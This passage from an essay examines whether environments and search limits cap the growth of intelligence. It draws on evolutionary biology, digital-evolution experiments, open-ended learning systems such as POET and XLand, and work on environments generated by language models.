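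The bottleneck partly supports Raj, because it suggests that the few bits that get through are valuable. But it also shows that an excellent learner can start with very little information compared with what it later holds. The whole genome, which encodes the rest of the body as well as the brain, is smaller than many video files.

Human evolution may have needed even fewer new bits. Worden infers from his limit that the brain has gained very little design information in the past 2 million years compared with what the mammalian brain already contained. At one bit per generation and 20 to 25 years per generation, the gain is at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. The true figure may be higher if recombination allows faster gains. Either figure is compatible with the third principle, under which a more general learner must be larger by some unspecified amount.

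### Can a designer do better than evolution?

Raj infers that no AI system will cross a threshold beyond which it can create more and more powerful systems in a very short time. The inference assumes that designers, human or artificial, cannot predict which changes will help. The factor 2^R comes from testing every combination because nobody knows which one is right.

Designers often know something about this in advance. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, calculates how a slight change to each parameter would affect the error on a batch of examples. It can therefore adjust billions of parameters at once without testing each change separately. Choosing a network's structure or training method is harder, but researchers can use theory and small experiments to reject bad ideas. Even crude predictions avoid many full tests. Someone who discards 999 out of 1,000 candidates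 before the full test, without losing the good one, has in effect reduced R by about 10 bits.

An existing AI system also starts with some information. In the general form of the argument, C is the number of bits in which the present agent differs from the nearest one that can learn the new goals efficiently. If C is 100,000, the upper estimate for recent human evolution, a search that gains 30 bits per round would take about 3,300 rounds. That is about 83,000 years if each test takes 25 years, or about nine years if each takes one day. Both figures assume a billion tests in every round and no ability to predict the results.

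AlphaZero could improve through quick tests, but it played in a simulator with exact rules. A system can't find out in a day whether a new design will run a company well for ten years unless it has a reliable simulator or a good theory. The argument against fast self-improvement is therefore stronger for abilities that only long tests reveal. Improvements may also become harder to find once the easy ones are gone, which would raise R.

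AI systems that do AI research can be used to test the premise directly. Researchers can measure how often the changes a system predicts will help actually do so in a full training run, and whether this success rate rises from one system to the next. The amount of code a system writes is a worse measure, because it could write a great deal and still have to try every idea at full scale. If the success rate stays close to that of random changes, the search for a better system remains exponential. If it rises, each system makes its successor easier to find, and the argument against fast self-improvement fails.

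## Whether complex environments produce complex minds in evolution

Even an efficient search produces better learners only if something rewards them. In nature the reward is survival and reproduction, and many biologists and philosophers think intelligence helps with these mainly in complex environments. If so, evolution in a simple environment might stop producing more complex minds long before it ran out of time or genome space.

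### What the environmental complexity thesis claims

In *Naturalism and teleology*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (1996) stated what he called the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with complexity in its environment. Complexity here mostly means variety, such as prey that move around or mates that differ in quality. According to a review of his book in Times Higher Education, the thesis is about why animals have a basic mental tool kit, whatever mechanisms produce it.

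A stronger claim is that complex environments cause minds to become more complex. This doesn't follow from the thesis, because animals can often cope with a varied environment without cognition. A poisonous animal, for example, is protected from predators whether or not it notices them. The stronger claim also requires that suitable mutations occur and that a better brain is a net benefit to the animal. Only this claim could support a ceiling on intelligence, since it implies that minds stop improving when the environment stops presenting new problems.

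Some of the demands may come from inside the body. In *The animal sensorimotor organization* (2017), Keijzer and Arnellos argue that early nervous systems evolved largely to coordinate sheets of contracting cells. To squirt water out of a balloon-shaped body, an animal has to contract much of the body at once while controlling the opening. They think this internal coordination had to exist before animals could respond to large objects around them. In *Complexity revisited*, a reply to them and other critics, Godfrey-Smith still sees value in his thesis but regrets having tied it to explanations that start from the environment. The disagreement matters less if we treat the nervous system as the agent, because the rest of the body is then part of its environment.

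### When information is worth its cost

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, modelled the first step towards cognition: using any information at all. Their example is a jellyfish that can either always flee or use touch sensors to decide when to flee from predators. Always fleeing wastes energy when no predator is near, while relying on a sensor means sometimes missing one. They define the complexity of the environment as the total loss from fleeing needlessly every time, divided by the total loss from missing every predator. This ratio is close to 1 when both errors matter about equally and close to 0 when only missing a predator matters.

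Suppose the jellyfish loses 5 units of fitness over its lifetime if it flees on every safe occasion and 10 if it misses every predator, so the complexity is 0.5. A poor sensor lets it stay put on 69% of safe occasions but makes it miss 31% of predators. Compared with always fleeing, it gains 3.5 units and loses 3.1. If it flees at weaker signals, the same sensor lets it stay put on 50% of safe occasions and miss only 16% of predators. It then gains 2.5 units and loses 1.6, a net benefit of 0.9. If building and running the sensor reduces fitness by 0.6 units, the sensor is worth having only with this bias towards fleeing. But if the jellyfish would lose 2 units instead of 5 by fleeing on every safe occasion, no threshold for fleeing gives a net benefit of more than about 0.1, and the sensor isn't worth having.

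The model therefore gives a reason why complexity should favour cognition, but it also shows that a regular danger can favour a biased response that makes a bad sensor useful. In real animals, sensors can use a lot of energy. A blowfly's retina uses 8% of the fly's energy, according to figures that Turner and colleagues cite. Once animals use information, selection in their model gradually adjusts the sensor and the bias until they reach a stable optimum. The model leaves out learning, so it covers only inherited sensors and biases.

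### Brain size, habitat and social life

Brains also use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Large brains should therefore evolve only where they bring large benefits, and biologists have looked for these benefits by comparing species.

The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that large brains help animals survive in variable or unfamiliar conditions. In 2005, Daniel Sol and colleagues reported that in more than 600 attempts to introduce birds to new regions, species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. In 2016, Ferran Sayol and colleagues compared more than 1,200 bird species and found that those in more variable environments tended to have larger brains.

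But large brains may be the cause of this pattern rather than the result. In 2017, Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero used the family tree of birds to work out which came first, and found that larger brains had often evolved before a lineage moved into variable habitats. Populations of large-brained birds were also more stable when conditions varied. So large brains do seem to help birds cope with variability, even if variability often didn't produce them.

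The social brain hypothesis instead attributes complex minds to the demands of living with other members of the species. In a large group, an animal has to keep track of allies, rivals and their relationships with one another. Robin Dunbar compared 36 genera of primates in 1992 and found that the relative size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, accounted for 76% of the variation in group size on a logarithmic scale.

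Later studies did not reliably reproduce the link between social life and brain size. In 2017, Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham analysed more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size while several measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf eaters of the same body size. Finding fruit may require more planning, because it is scattered and ripens at different times, but fruit also provides more energy to support a large brain. In the same year, Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton tested two large primate datasets. They found links between brain size and ecological factors such as diet and home range size, but little evidence for an effect of group size. Their results also differed between the two datasets, even when they used the same species and explanatory factors.

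This instability is a serious problem for both hypotheses. A hundred monkey species may have inherited large brains and social habits from a single ancestor, so they can't be counted as a hundred independent observations. Statistical methods can use the family tree to correct for this, but they can't account for every other difference between species. Brain size is also a crude measure of cognition, because parrots and crows pack neurons much more densely than most mammals. A correlation across species can rule out some explanations and make others more plausible, but it rarely identifies the cause.

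Similar problems arise even with bacteria. Lyon reports in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* that microbiologists treat the number of signalling proteins encoded in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its environment is. But this number doesn't always indicate how complex the bacterium's behaviour is.

Experiments can separate cause from effect. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains and reported in 2013 that brain size differed by about 9% after two generations. Large-brained females did better on a numerical learning task, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. This is good evidence that larger brains have drawbacks as well as benefits, but it does not show what favours large brains in the wild, because the researchers chose which fish bred.

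### Evolving brains for harder tasks

In a simulation, researchers can change the environment and hold everything else constant. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, evolved simple artificial animals, or animats, in a maze. Each had six sensors, two outputs for movement and four internal bits. The maze was a series of walls, each with one door. In every doorway, a signal indicated whether the next door was to the animat's right, and the signal vanished when the animat moved on. To use it, the animat had to store one bit until it reached the next wall.

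They ran evolution 64 times, with 300 animats per generation for 50,000 generations. The complexity of the evolved networks was closely related to their success. The best measure of how far a network combined information from its different parts had a rank correlation of 0.937 with final fitness. The best animat reached 88% of the maximum score, compared with 93% for a hand-written controller, and used only one of its four internal bits as memory. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, also evolved animats in a maze and found that the minimum brain complexity rose with fitness, although unsuccessful animats could have complex brains too.

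Since the maze did not get harder, these experiments show that adapting to an environment can increase complexity, but not that a more complex environment increases it further. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) tested the second claim with four versions of a game. Blocks drifted down and sideways, and an animat had to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid the rest. It had two sensors with a gap between them, four internal elements and two outputs. Evolution ran 50 times per version, with 100 animats per generation for 60,000 generations.

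| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final score | Best score with one internal element | Correlation of score with number of "concepts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 92% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 75% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 83% | 78% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 3, 6 | 4, 5 | 80% | 77% | 0.71 |

In Task 1, only the blocks the animat had to avoid were wide enough to trigger both sensors at once, so it could recognise them immediately. It still needed memory to tell which way a block was moving. In Task 2, no block could trigger both sensors, so the animat had to remember earlier signals to judge a block's size as well as its direction. Task 4 required it to combine signals from at least three time steps.

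Albantakis and colleagues counted "concepts", which are elements or groups of elements whose current state constrains the network's past and future in a way that their smaller parts do not. They also measured integrated information, which is roughly how much cutting the network at its weakest link changes these constraints. Both measures come from a theory of consciousness, but using them to describe a circuit doesn't require accepting the theory. Animats evolved more concepts and more integrated information in Task 4 than in Task 1, although they scored lower in Task 4. The difference in these measures was larger among runs with similar scores.

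The number of block sizes mattered less than the memory needed to tell them apart. At similar scores, Task 3 led to only slightly more complex brains than Task 2, despite having twice as many sizes. When the researchers disabled one sensor in Task 1, the animats evolved brains about as complex as those in Task 4. The blocks were the same, but the animats had to rely more on memory because they had one fewer sensor. The complexity a task demands therefore depends on the agent's body as well as its surroundings.

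This is the clearest evidence that harder demands cause more complex brains, but the brains were tiny, and their limit of four internal elements affected the result. Albantakis and colleagues point out that a network of separate modules could solve any of these tasks with enough elements and time. An integrated network needs fewer elements, so selection would have favoured integration less in a larger brain.

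The scores also show two of the ceilings from the small worlds. In Task 1, 13 of the 50 runs ended with a perfect score. This required only two internal elements, so the task put no pressure on those animats to evolve further. In Task 4, the average score was 80%, but one run reached 98%, so a much better brain was possible within the same limits. Evolution usually failed to find it, and a harder task would not have helped those runs.

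### Information about the environment in a genome

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Travis Collier proposed a way to measure adaptation without examining brains. In *Evolution of biological complexity* (2000), they defined a genome's complexity as the information it contains about its environment. They estimated this by comparing the genomes in a well-adapted population. If selection removes every individual with a different letter at some position, that position carries information. If any letter works equally well, it carries none. For DNA, which has four letters, the estimate is

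C = 2L − ΣH

where L is the number of positions and H is the entropy at each position across the population. A position where everybody has the same letter adds 2 bits, and one where all four letters are equally common adds none. The estimate can be wrong if positions affect one another, or if individuals share a letter only because they have a recent common ancestor.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure is zero for a random genome. It also depends on the environment, so an unchanged genome can lose complexity when conditions change. Adami and colleagues argued that natural selection must increase this kind of complexity in a fixed environment, because it keeps useful information and removes the rest. They tested this in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time.

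A fixed environment, however, limits how much information a genome can gain. Standish notes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that the Avida researchers gave extra processing time to programs that solved a series of arithmetic tasks. The programs became more complex under these conditions. But once a population has solved every task on such a list, it can gain further information only by solving the tasks more efficiently or copying itself better.

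### Where digital evolution levels off

Russell Standish measured the complexity of programs in Tierra, an earlier system by the ecologist Tom Ray that has no such tasks. Tierra's programs also copy themselves and compete for processing time, but they can interact and use one another's code. Standish defined a program's complexity as its length minus the number of instructions that could change without affecting its behaviour. If a program has 80 instructions and 20 of them can be anything, its complexity is 60 instructions, or 300 bits. To compare behaviour, he made the programs from one long run compete in pairs, which left 26 distinct types.

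The longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. The most complex type in Standish's table, at about 70 instructions, was present at the start. The nine types that first appeared after two billion instructions of computing time all had complexities between 26 and 44. Measuring only length would have suggested steady progress, but the extra length was mostly code that made no difference to behaviour.

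Standish reports a common view that programs in Tierra and Avida quickly adapt to a fairly simple world and exhaust its possibilities. His results fit this view, since a program in Tierra needs little more than the ability to copy itself and survive its neighbours. But he measured only one run, which he says was not especially long, and did not vary the environment. The growth in Avida after researchers added tasks is better evidence, although Avida differs from Tierra in other ways.

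A population can stop improving because it has exhausted what its environment offers or because its search is stuck, and the two can look the same. Witkowski and Ikegami (2019), in *How to Make Swarms Open-Ended?*, observe that most evolutionary algorithms either settle on a solution quickly or get stuck in a small part of the space of possibilities. They argue that complex behaviour needs a richer environment, with more varied sources of energy and more ways to survive. A richer environment would help a population that has exhausted its current one, but a stuck population might need different mutations or more time.

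In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) tried to remove the fitness score altogether. Her digital organisms have to use resources to maintain their genomes, and they must stay within resource limits. The system adjusts these limits to keep 70–90% of the population viable, and it brings back old genomes when novelty runs low. Evolution remained active in 7 of 12 runs of 10,000 generations, which by her definition means that at least a tenth of genetic changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. But in all seven, the organisms' complexity levelled off at 140 to 155 on a scale based on data compression.

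With only 12 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 83%. Sharma also devised the measures herself, and other researchers have yet to validate them. Selection still operated, since the system favored organisms with better energy efficiency, resource gathering and stability. The rules may also have caused the plateau. Part of the penalty on an organism rises with genome length to the power of 1.5, so that part is eight times as large for a genome four times as long. At some length, this penalty could outweigh any benefit of further complexity.

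In a second experiment, Sharma let organisms change their surroundings by releasing a chemical. She compared ten runs with ten controls in which organisms incurred the penalty for releasing the chemical but released nothing. Each run lasted 50,000 generations. The chemical made no difference to complexity, but the measure that had levelled off at 140 to 155 was zero in both groups. The organisms may have done too little for it to detect, so the experiment is weak evidence that changing the environment doesn't increase complexity.

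### Growing complexity without selection for it

Complexity levels off easily in simulations, but it has grown over the history of life. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this growth needs no special explanation. He reasoned that life began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so it had more room to become complex than to become simpler. Even if lineages gain and lose complexity equally often, the most complex species will become more complex over time, while most species remain simple, as bacteria have.

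For example, suppose a million lineages start at the minimum complexity. At every step, each gains or loses one unit of complexity with equal probability, but none can fall below the minimum. After 10,000 steps, the average lineage will be about 80 units above the minimum and the most complex one about 500, even though nothing in this process favours complexity. This growth has no ceiling, but it slows down, and doubling these figures takes four times as many steps.

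The biologist Daniel McShea called such a trend passive, as opposed to a driven trend, in which lineages tend to become more complex. He proposed telling them apart by two signs of a passive trend: the minimum complexity stays the same, and descendants of an already complex ancestor become simpler as often as they become more complex. When he compared the backbones of fossil and later mammals, he found no general tendency for descendants' backbones to be more complex.

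Other fossils suggest a driven trend. In 2008, Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills compared 12 pairs of crustacean groups, each made up of a living group and a related group that went extinct more than 250 million years ago. The living group had more varied limbs in 10 or 11 of the pairs, depending on the measure. Chance alone would rarely produce so many increases. But a trend in limbs may have little to do with minds, and some features could follow a passive trend while others follow a driven one.

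*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017) notes that complex cognition evolved independently in vertebrates, molluscs and arthropods. This makes a single lucky accident unlikely, but passive spread could also produce several complex lineages. The falling-block experiments are harder to explain by passive spread. All the animats started with no connections, so their brains could only become more complex, and some growth would have occurred without selection. But passive spread should have been similar in all four tasks, while the actual growth depended on how much memory the task required.

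### Other species as part of the environment

An environment may keep making new demands if it contains other evolving species. When prey get better at hiding, their predators face a harder problem, and any improvement in the predators makes survival harder for the prey. Bedau (1996), in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, argues that almost any contact between organisms has such effects. He describes a simulated world where food never runs out or moves and agents can only walk and eat. The agents can't sense one another, but two of them can't occupy the same place. Each agent's movements therefore affect which food its neighbours can reach, and their responses change its surroundings in turn.

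Some experiments support the idea. In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020), animats evolved less integrated brains when their success did not depend on other animats. Luis Zaman and colleagues reported in 2014 that programs in Avida evolved more complex functions when they evolved alongside parasites. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared at least one logical function, so hosts could escape by evolving new ones. However, this arrangement rewarded novelty directly, and the researchers had fixed the list of functions in advance, so competition between hosts and parasites could help a population evolve those functions faster but could not add to the list.

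Tierra is evidence that coevolution isn't enough to increase complexity. Its programs included parasites that used other programs' code to copy themselves, and hyperparasites that took processing time from others, yet Standish found no growth in complexity. A parasite that uses its host's copying code no longer needs its own, so it can succeed by becoming simpler. Tapeworms have similarly lost their guts because they live in their hosts' food. Coevolution therefore favours more complex minds only when the best response to a rival is to outwit it, and often a simpler response is enough.

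## Generating harder environments without end

Since coevolution does not reliably favour intelligence, researchers have tried to build systems that deliberately produce new challenges suited to their agents' current abilities. If such a system never ran out of useful challenges, the environment would no longer limit the agents' intelligence, but memory, computing time or a failure to find better agents still could.

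### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, obstacle courses or game-playing programs. The observer studies the first t of them, builds a statistical model and uses it to predict a later one, number T. The expected error of this prediction is ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

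- Novelty: after any artifact T there eventually comes an artifact T′ that is harder to predict from the same t observations, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: the more artifacts the observer has seen, the better it predicts any given later one, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) if t < t′ < T.

Suppose that ℓ(t, T) = 1 − t/T. An observer who has seen 10 artifacts has an error of 0.5 on the 20th and 0.9 on the 100th. After 50 artifacts, the error on the 100th falls to 0.5. Both conditions always hold, but the error never reaches 1. The definition therefore requires artifacts to keep getting harder to predict but allows their difficulty to approach a limit.

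A television that shows random static is not open-ended. An observer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to new channels, each with its own randomly chosen statistics, the channels may keep surprising the observer. But the channels are unrelated, so watching the earlier ones doesn't help predict the next.

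A finite system can be open-ended only for a while. Someone who reads every Wikipedia article on elliptic curve cryptography will eventually find nothing new there. If a system follows fixed rules and can produce only finitely many different artifacts, one of them will fit the observer's current prediction worst, and nothing harder can follow it. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model the dataset.

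Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads all of Wikipedia in order of difficulty may find it open-ended until their memory is full and they start to forget earlier articles. A reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, so a longer reading history no longer makes the next article easier. An observer who had more memory or compressed the articles better could continue for longer. Hughes and colleagues also give a version of the definition that counts the bits an observer needs to encode each artifact. Like interactivity, this version depends on how much the past helps to compress the future.

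### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a system that produces problems and their solutions together. The problems are obstacle courses in a two-dimensional simulation. The solutions are neural networks of about 2,800 parameters, each of which controls a two-legged walker. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and it solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. POET begins with flat ground and a random network. It then trains its walkers continually, and at regular intervals it also creates courses and transfers walkers:

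1. Creating courses. When a walker scores at least 200, POET can copy its course and randomly change the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height or number of the steps, or the roughness of the ground. It keeps the new course only if the walker that starts there scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are hopeless or trivial. Unfamiliar courses get priority, and the oldest ones make way when there are too many.
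2. Training. For each walker, POET tries 512 random variations of the network's parameters and shifts the parameters towards the variations that scored well.
3. Transferring walkers. POET tries out walkers from all the other courses on each course, and replaces the current walker if one of them does better.

Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new networks on them directly, with five attempts per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. The walkers learned to stop in front of a dangerous obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. POET's successful walkers had networks of the same size, so the new networks had enough memory for a solution, but the search did not find one.

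More gradual training helped in another comparison. A walker started on flat ground and moved to slightly harder courses until it reached the target course or used up its training steps. It often solved the easiest class of targets but fell well short of the harder ones. In the hardest class, the ground was at least 4.5 times as rough and the widest gaps at least twice as wide as in the standard difficult version of the task.

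This comparison favoured POET in two ways. The researchers chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved. They also matched training steps only along the chain of courses that led to each target, leaving out the steps POET used on its other courses. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The result is good evidence that a broad search can find solutions that a single planned path misses, but it doesn't show that the broad search needs little computation.

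Transfers seem to explain much of POET's success. In each run, POET checked about 19,000 times whether to replace a walker, and did so about half the time. When the researchers switched transfers off, POET solved no courses in the hardest class. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into a crouching shuffle. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to flat ground, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

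POET can still run out of problems. Eight numbers and a random seed define each course, and each number has a maximum. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can eventually "max out" the difficulty, and that a walker with a fixed body can jump only so far. They suggest using a richer encoding for the courses and letting the body evolve too.

### XLand and the adaptive agent

DeepMind created a much larger space of tasks, called XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a combination of a three-dimensional world, a game and the other players. A grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10^16 landscapes. Goals built from relations such as holding, seeing or being near an object allow more than 10^37 two-player games.

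The tasks are less varied than these numbers suggest. Holding a yellow sphere and holding a purple one are different goals, but Stooke and colleagues treat them as equally hard, and an agent that has learned one has very little left to learn about the other. The number of tasks is therefore as poor a guide to demanded complexity as the number of states.

Training on a fixed mixture of tasks did not produce a generally capable agent, so the researchers kept changing the mixture to suit what the agents could currently learn. They also trained several generations of agents, each of which began by imitating the previous generation and could play alongside or against its policies. In every test task that humans could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag it had not encountered before, the final agent earned some reward, which is a much lower standard than playing well.

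In the next version of XLand, objects could also react with one another. When a yellow sphere came near a black cube, for example, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA to discover such rules by experiment. AdA gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. Its parameters stay fixed during the test, so it has to hold everything it learns about the task in working memory. With more trials, it improved on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players, though the humans complained of lag that may have lowered their scores.

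The team varied the agent and its tasks separately, which makes AdA unusually informative about what limits a learner.

| What the team varied | Range | Effect on scores in new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main network | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Rose roughly as a power law, more steeply when AdA had more trials |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 time steps | Rose in a similar way, again more steeply with more trials |
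| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher with more tasks, especially for the larger network |
| Complexity of training tasks | Simpler or more complex, with the same number of tasks | Simple tasks could limit the benefit of a larger network |

Scores after five trials kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though five trials last at most 1,500 steps. These memory lengths are theoretical and include information that reaches the agent only through summaries of earlier steps. Even the longest memory gave direct access to only the last 700 steps. The Adaptive Agents Team suggest that the network can use stored records more easily than information in summaries. A longer memory may therefore help by making information easier to access as well as by adding capacity.

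The last row of the table shows one limit hiding another. A researcher who tried larger networks only on simple tasks might conclude that size hardly matters, when the tasks were the bottleneck. The larger network also gained more from the larger set of tasks, perhaps because it is more prone to overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of a small set of tasks that don't help on others.

These experiments have some weaknesses. The team trained only once per setting, after seeing little variation between runs. They stopped before the models had finished improving, and the same small teacher network guided the early training of every model size. The largest network was also not always the best choice for a given amount of computation.

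AdA did not keep acquiring new abilities indefinitely either. According to Hughes and colleagues, novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the range of tasks and the network were both too limited. They therefore call AdA open-ended with a time horizon of about one month, and expect that it would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times as much computation.

### Environments written by language models

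Every XLand task uses the building blocks its designers provided. A general programming language removes this restriction, since a program can describe any computable environment. OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses language models to propose tasks for a simulated robot, write the code for each environment and its reward, and judge whether each task is interestingly different from earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues think that such models can keep a search from producing tasks that are new but pointless, because they have learned from human writing what people find interesting. The same training could bias them towards ideas that people have already had.

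A learned simulator also removes the need for code. Google DeepMind's Genie (2024) learned from videos to generate each new frame in response to a player's actions. Genie 3 (2025) turns a text description into a world that a user can explore in real time, but the world stays consistent for only a few minutes. This restricts what an agent can learn there, because remembering what was behind a door doesn't help if the simulator later generates something different.

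Much recent work generates environments for training language models that use software. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that generate working websites and collections of tools, along with tasks for an agent and programs that check whether it completed them. Environments made with code take so little work to produce that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) treats their number as something to scale up, like model size and the amount of training experience.

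In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) use a language model to write simple apps for things like shopping, music or messaging. For each app, the model designs a database and writes functions that read or change it. It then writes a task, a program that checks for success, a starting database and a solution. The system keeps the task only if the checker rejects the untouched database and accepts the result of running the solution. The researchers generated 458,752 tasks in 64 apps with more than 10,000 functions.

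Other systems start from software that people have written. RepoFactory, the system in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), takes an existing program, hides its code and asks an agent to rebuild the whole program from a description. The agent succeeds if its version passes the original program's tests. RepoFactory then revises the program, the description and the tests for up to 12 rounds to make the project larger or its parts more dependent on one another. It has produced 10,159 environments, and the typical hidden program has about 4,200 lines of code.

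### Do more environments keep helping?

*RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on increasingly large collections of environments and tested them on 50 others. All four did better on the test environments when they had trained on more environments. Each environment could already generate unlimited problems, so the paper concludes that more data alone is not enough. In *EnvScaler* (2026), the improvement did not depend mainly on how closely the training environments resembled the tests, which suggests that the models had learned somewhat general skills.

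The gain from each added environment tends to shrink. In *EnvScaler*, the first 20 environments brought the largest improvement, and scores rose more slowly after that. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, with smaller gains after 500. Smaller gains don't necessarily mean that a ceiling is near. If every tenfold increase in environments added 10 points, going from 10 to 100 would take 90 new environments and going from 1,000 to 10,000 would take 9,000, but scores would keep rising until they reached the test's maximum.

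Such curves are easy to misread. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because scores rose more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would probably have been smaller even if every environment were equally useful. In *From Repositories to Training Environments*, the first 3,000 environments raised the score from 23.8% to 36.5%, or 4.2 points per thousand, and the next 2,577 raised it to 46.4%, or 3.8 points per thousand. The paper is right that scores had not levelled off, but it also claims that gains become more pronounced beyond 3,000 environments, when on average scores were rising slightly more slowly.

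The variety of tasks may also matter more than their number. Szot and colleagues trained 849 models on different mixtures of apps, tasks and databases. As the training budget grew, new apps and new databases became more valuable than more tasks of the same kind. The researchers then used the runs with less computation to predict the scores of the runs with the most. A formula that used only the number of tasks had an average error of 0.171 on a normalised score, compared with 0.029 for a formula that included the mixture. If scores level off as tasks are added, it may therefore be only because the new tasks are too similar to the old ones.

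Training in harder environments also seems to help. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a way to make existing environments harder, which lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate on one set of tasks from 87% to 29%. In all nine comparisons, training on examples from the harder versions gave better results than training on the originals. Similarly, training raised the score to 46.4% with RepoFactory's rounds of revision and to 41.3% without them.

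Many of these gains come from imitation, so the teacher's ability is another limit. In the work by Szot and colleagues and the RepoFactory experiments, a stronger model attempted the tasks and a smaller one learned from its successful attempts. RepoFactory's teacher made five attempts at each of the 10,159 environments, but only 5,577 of them yielded good enough attempts. If the tasks became too hard for the teacher, the student would have no successful attempts to learn from. The teacher scores 55.9% on the main test and the student 46.4%, so the student may reach this limit fairly soon. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, doesn't need a teacher, but some of those attempts must still succeed.

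### Can a generator exceed its own complexity?

Suppose a generator is a fixed program that uses no random numbers or outside data and produces one environment after another. Anyone with the generator and the number n can reproduce the nth environment by running the generator until it gets there. This gives a bound:

K(nth environment) ≤ K(generator) + log₂ n + a small term

The small term consists of a constant for the instructions and about 2 log₂ log₂ n bits to mark where the number n ends. If the generator takes a million bits to describe, its trillionth environment takes at most about 50 bits more, plus the constant. So a generator can produce environments more complex than itself, but their complexity can grow only very slowly. A 1,000-bit generator would have to produce far more environments than there are atoms in the observable universe before one could be twice as complex as the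 generator.

The bound applies to the first n environments together, because the same short program could output the whole series. A million environments from one generator therefore contain hardly more information than the generator does. This may partly explain why unlimited data from a single environment were not enough in *RLVE*.

With unlimited computing time, an agent could master the entire series using a program not much longer than the generator, because it could work out the best policy for each environment from that environment's description. It would also need about log₂ n bits to record that it was in the nth environment. The demanded complexity of a fixed generator's environments, measured in bits of policy, therefore hardly grows.

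Random numbers get around the bound, but not usefully. A short program with access to coin tosses can create a quiz with a million random answers, and a perfect score requires about a million bits of memory. The program can keep creating new quizzes, but like the randomly chosen television channels, each is unrelated to the last, so an agent that had memorised a thousand of them would be no better prepared for the next.

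Outside data are more useful. RepoFactory draws on thousands of programs that people wrote to solve real problems, so those programs count as part of the generator in the bound. Language models also add a lot of information, since a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters occupies 1.6 trillion bits, far more than any single environment it writes. The bound is therefore unlikely to limit present systems.

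The work required to solve an environment can grow without any such bound. For example, a generator with little more than the rules of Go and a counter could present positions on larger and larger boards, and the agent would have to determine which player can force a win. In 1983, J. M. Robson proved that under the Japanese rules for repeated positions, the time needed to determine this grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. An agent whose thinking time grows only as a fixed power of the board's size will therefore get some positions wrong, however much it has already stored.

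Finding proofs can be harder still. A generator could go through all the statements in a formal system of logic and reward an agent for proving those that have proofs. No computable formula gives an upper limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof based on the statement's length. If one did, a program could decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement.

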